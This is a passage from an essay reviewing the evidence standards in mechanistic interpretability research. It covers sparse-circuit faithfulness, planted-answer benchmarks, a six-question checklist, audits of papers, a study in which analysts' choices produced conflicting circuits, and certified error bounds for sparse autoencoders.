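These circuits aren't a known answer either. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by one of the researchers behind the sparse circuits, states that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available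 measures.

Results on sparse models may not carry over to dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have an understandable role. It found such a role for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, and for a far smaller fraction in the dense models used for comparison. Tests on sparse models alone might have suggested that the procedure would work equally well on a dense model such as Pythia.

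Making weights sparse also takes much more compute than making activations sparse. Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the capability of frontier models.

They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was smaller in a second example. This is evidence that the translated activations affect the dense model's behaviour, but the dense model might use them in a different circuit from the sparse model's.

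### Whether a benchmark can replace judgement

In an online discussion, one researcher argued that loose methods are acceptable in the rest of machine learning because public benchmarks eliminate bad ideas. Interpretability has no score for whether researchers understand a network's internals, so they have to ask, for each claim, how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

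One of InterpBench's creators replied that networks with planted answers could provide the missing score. Researchers would then only have to build a sufficiently realistic network, rather than try to address every source of doubt. The idea is attractive because a planted answer can expose mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and many researchers can reuse the same network.

The critic agreed that such networks are valuable but argued that people can't be sure a realistically trained network learned the algorithm they expected, or that a network forced to learn a particular algorithm is realistic. A higher score on InterpBench therefore can't replace ordinary scientific caution the way a higher score on a capability benchmark sometimes can.

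For now, the results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark support the critic. Someone who trusted the planted network's scores would have rejected exact patching for GPT-2 small and accepted information flow routes for Llama. But there is still a case for planted networks, because checking individual claims can't show how often a method is wrong. Scores from planted networks are evidence about the method, and researchers have to combine them with evidence about the particular claim.

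### What a pass allows

After a method passes on a testbed, a researcher can report how often it recovered planted circuits or features of a given kind. If she then applies the method to a language model, she can present the result as a candidate explanation and cite that recovery rate, but she can't yet claim that the model works as the explanation describes.

For that, she needs an experiment on the language model itself, with new prompts for which the explanation and its most plausible rival predict different results. The type of experiment depends on the claim:

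- If the claim is that a circuit carries out a behaviour, she should remove its parts in groups as well as one at a time, in case there are backups.
- If the claim is that activations represent a variable, she should swap them between inputs and repeat the whole search on networks with random weights.
- If the claim is that a feature has a certain meaning, she should also test it on text unrelated to the task.

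If a method fails on the testbed, a researcher should not use it on a language model until she knows why it failed. She may suspect that a gradient-based method failed only because the testbed network's output probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the gradients were small. She can then train a network with the same circuit but less extreme probabilities and run the method again. If it still fails, small gradients were not the only cause.

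## How published explanations measure up to the two criteria

Someone who reads about a new explanation of a network usually can't rerun the experiments, but she can ask whether they would have exposed a false explanation. Six questions cover most of what she needs to know:

1. **Claim.** Did the researchers state a claim that some result would contradict?
2. **Faithfulness.** Did they measure faithfulness, and declare how they ablated components?
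3. **Null model.** Did they compare the score with what chance alone would produce?
4. **Rival.** Did they test a prediction on which a plausible rival explanation disagrees?
5. **Ground truth.** Has anybody tried the method on networks with a known algorithm, or on planted features?
6. **New data.** Did they test the explanation on data that played no part in finding it?

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (July 2026), also includes falsifiable claims and tests of faithfulness in its checklist. The other three items are a precise definition of the goal, a real application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The last two concern usefulness, and people can benefit from an explanation that isn't faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help somebody,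 not research on model internals for the sake of understanding.

The other four questions and the demand to declare ablation choices follow from the evidence in the earlier sections. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* includes some of the same demands. It recommends that researchers report their ablation settings, recover known mechanisms in compiled transformers before they study opaque models, and reject any circuit explanation that survives when they randomise the weights or labels.

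### How often papers meet these standards

Moshkovitz and colleagues made the largest count, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. In 56% of the papers, the authors claimed to have tested faithfulness. While 77% proposed a new method, only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so these figures are rough.

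The 56% is based on authors' claims, so it doesn't show how many of the tests were sound. The remaining papers may not all have needed a test, because about half of all the papers concern models designed to be interpretable, whose explanations may be faithful by construction. Only about a fifth of all the papers deal mainly with mechanistic interpretability.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) report a much smaller audit, which looked for falsifiability tests in ten interpretability papers. None had a full test, and three had a partial one, a sensitivity analysis. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, a single person coded them, and they warn that the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

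Lin and Liu also set a demanding standard. They record no falsifiability test for the indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues ran a search that could have shown the circuit to be incomplete, and it did. Lin and Liu want researchers to test the *assumptions* that connect such results to a causal claim, for instance that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. They later had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. The coders agreed about falsifiability on 77% of the papers, but an abstract often doesn't show which tests the full paper contains.

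There seems to be no comparable count of how often researchers test explanations against null models, rival explanations, known ground truth or new data, or of how often they declare their ablation choices.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked the explanations in a recent project. The most common method (44%) was comparison with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. About 35% had used a quantitative measure. Almost a quarter had not checked at all, and most of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey is weak evidence about that field.

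### Two analysts, two explanations

An explanation may depend on the researchers' choices even when they declare all of them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the August 2026 study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Mahale found that two combinations of settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers, among other things, the system's "general logic", and Mahale wanted to know whether a circuit could serve as evidence in such a filing. The circuit would be of little use as evidence if a second competent analyst, with the same model and tool, would file something incompatible.

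The study varied seven choices:

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| What the circuit search optimises | 7, of which 1 failed to run |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| How to alter the prompts that supply replacement values | 4, for the 5 ablation methods that use them |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold that the circuit has to reach | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Random seed, which determines the sample of prompts | 5 |

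Without the search that failed to run, this makes 15,840 combinations. In 7,561 of them, some circuit reached the threshold.

On average, two of these circuits shared 14% of their combined edges, and the median was 4%. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and even if a 10,000-edge circuit contains all of a 10-edge one, they share just 0.1% of their combined edges. Given the number of circuits of each size, the difference in size alone limits the overlap to 4% or less in about 47% of pairs.

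Circuit size also affects the statements. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components and pointed to early layers, while the second most common attributed it to only a few and pointed to late layers. Mahale's figures imply that all circuits with 5,000 or more edges gave the first statement, and that they make up 87% of the circuits that gave it. So the contradiction is partly between large circuits and small ones. A behaviour that begins in early layers and finishes in late ones could also produce both statements, depending on which part of the path a metric weights most heavily.

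To control for size, Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and left size out of the statement. The statements still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the search results carry some information. Agreeing on one setting in advance would help, but not enough. With size back in the statement, using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced the share of differing pairs only from 73% to 59%.

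Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. Mahale therefore recorded which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

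This is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it seems, because many of these circuits could not do the task alone. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. They may have qualified because of the comprehensiveness metric, which a circuit passed in 3,947 of 3,960 cases. Comprehensiveness normally measures how much removing a circuit hurts performance, and removal can hurt performance even when the circuit cannot do the task alone. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, but their few errors were also on largely different prompts. A better test would use only circuits that do the task well and swap activations between inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

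Mahale proposes that regulators treat an explanation as fit to file only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the defensible analyses produce the same statement, depending on how strict the regulator is. In this study, the most common statement came from 41% of them. The regulator then doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But a flawed method can give every analyst the same false answer, and a company could reach the threshold by declaring a narrow range of settings. Passing therefore would not show that a circuit is faithful, though failing is a good reason not to rely on it as evidence. The study covers only one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on a Pythia model.

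### One explanation against the checklist

Suppose a company filed the most common statement as its explanation of GPT-2 small, that the model completes these sentences with many components, mainly in its early layers. Mahale doesn't endorse this statement, but it is a recent explanation of a language model with all its settings recorded.

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Pass | A fixed rule turns each circuit into a statement, so other analyses can contradict it. 59% of them did. |
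| Faithfulness | Pass | The metrics and ablation choices are all on record, although one metric rejected 0.3% of cases and another 78%. |
| Null model | Partly | The comparison was with random circuits of the same size, but not with random networks. |
| Rival | Fail | No experiment tested a prediction on which the early-layer and late-layer statements differ. |
| Ground truth | Partly | Mahale didn't use planted circuits. Others have tried related search methods on them, and these ranked edges well but missed many true ones. |
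| New data | Fail | The seeds drew different prompts, but Mahale reports no separate set for testing the statement. |

The null model weakens the company's explanation more than "partly" suggests. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 heads and MLPs, so they all lead to a single statement too. Most of the support for the explanation comes from circuits of at least 5,000 edges, and at that size random circuits agree with one another just as well. The most useful fix would be to describe the steps the model carries out instead of where they happen, because a claim about steps predicts the effect of swapping activations.

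### What a guarantee covers

Many explanations of language models describe a stand-in for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, and an auditor then reads the stand-in's active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how well this works when someone rewords the input. They used publicly released SAEs and transcoders for five open models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters.

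For each sentence, they replaced words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase the text, and recorded the activations for every version. They took the range of each coordinate separately to build a box containing all these activations. They then searched the box for the point that kept the fewest of the sentence's 20 strongest features in the top 20.

After changes to a single word, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features survived this search on average, depending on the model and the stand-in. After a complete rephrasing, roughly 5 to 14 survived. In one example, the request was "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", and one permitted change was "someone" to "somebody". The search removed all four biological features from the top eight.

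But a box also contains activations that no rewording produces. If two versions of a sentence have the activations (1, 4) and (3, 2), the box includes (1, 2) and (3, 4) as well. The example therefore doesn't show that writing "somebody" would mislead an auditor. The model's own prediction may also change with the wording, as GPT-2's next-word prediction did for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should change its prediction when the model does.

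Ladner and Althoff therefore also compare the stand-in with the model directly. For an MLP $M$, a transcoder $T$ and a box $\mathcal{H}$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove that

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert M(h) - T(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta,$$

meaning that no coordinate of the two outputs differs by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the box. For an SAE, $M(h)$ is simply $h$. The software passes the whole box through both networks and overestimates the possible outputs wherever it can't calculate them exactly. The bound therefore also holds for points that nobody tried, and Ladner and Althoff prove that it does. A separate search for bad points shows how large the error gets at least.

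In layer 1 of a Llama model, the median limits on the SAE's largest error were 0.06 and 0.23 for one-word changes, and 0.19 and 1.9 for full rephrasings. The errors grew in later layers in all five models. Part of this growth may be harmless, because activations also tend to grow with depth and $\delta$ is not measured relative to their size.

The proof guarantees a maximum error for one layer and one box, not for the whole model. Connecting the guarantees for successive layers would require larger boxes, about five times larger in GPT-2's layer 6. Even a tiny $\delta$ would not show that the features are right, since some SAEs reconstruct activations very accurately while misidentifying planted features.

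Ladner and Althoff also retrained a GPT-2 SAE to keep its error small throughout the box. This lowered the guaranteed maximum by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. They could still prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that the feature would survive any change within the box. For very small boxes, close to the original sentence, the retrained SAE's guaranteed maximum was almost three times the original SAE's.

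### Why the gap persists

Researchers have no agreed measure of a good explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that people judge SAEs, circuits and steering vectors by different standards, although all three can steer a model's outputs. They propose five dimensions for every method:

- whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour it covers
- whether its findings are stable across seeds and settings
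- whether the components it names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use the result

They accept that other metrics may be just as suitable and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. Two researchers who adopt the framework could therefore still disagree about whether an explanation passes.

Thorough checks also take a lot of resources. Barez and colleagues expect that a full evaluation on all five dimensions could take too many for large studies. The proofs by Ladner and Althoff typically took 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. At that rate, checking 200 sentences on all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take more than two days, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. But the resources needed can't fully explain why checks are left out, because randomising a network's weights takes little computation and writing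 down a threshold in advance takes none.

Researchers are also rewarded for a good story in ways they often aren't for a careful check. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often show how understandable their results are but pay less attention to faithfulness, and many present only examples where their method works. Users don't correct for this. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 47% had chosen a method because it was popular, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

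Another problem is that most testbeds are small. Researchers who study large models have little reason to try a method on a tiny network if they think passing the test won't convince anyone.

### Replies to the criticism

Causal and mechanistic researchers already state falsifiable hypotheses more often than others did, although *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates these as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Their conclusions also often go beyond what their experiments show. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who makes a model refuse more requests by changing some activations. This doesn't show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Many papers would do better on the checklist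 if they claimed less.

An explanation can also be useful when it is only partly faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that someone deciding only whether to rely on one answer may not need a faithful explanation. In their survey, 76% of respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. However, people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found that some users are enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Measuring usefulness directly is better, and Barez and colleagues suggest testing how much better people predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it.

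Some researchers would rather judge methods by practical tests than aim for full understanding, an approach known as *pragmatic interpretability*. Joshi and colleagues consider this a useful alternative, but note that a method's success on one test doesn't show when it will succeed on another. For example, a probe may detect a concept accurately even though steering the model along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour.

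Standards may also emerge on their own as researchers try out new methods, just as practical success in deep learning came before theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt it. Deep learning had predictive accuracy as a clear measure of progress, and they see no such measure for explainability. A practical test does provide one for a single task, and it shortens the checklist. Someone who claims only that a probe detects harmful requests doesn't have to defend an account of the model's inner steps, but she still has to compare the probe with a simple baseline and test it on requests that she didn't use to build it.
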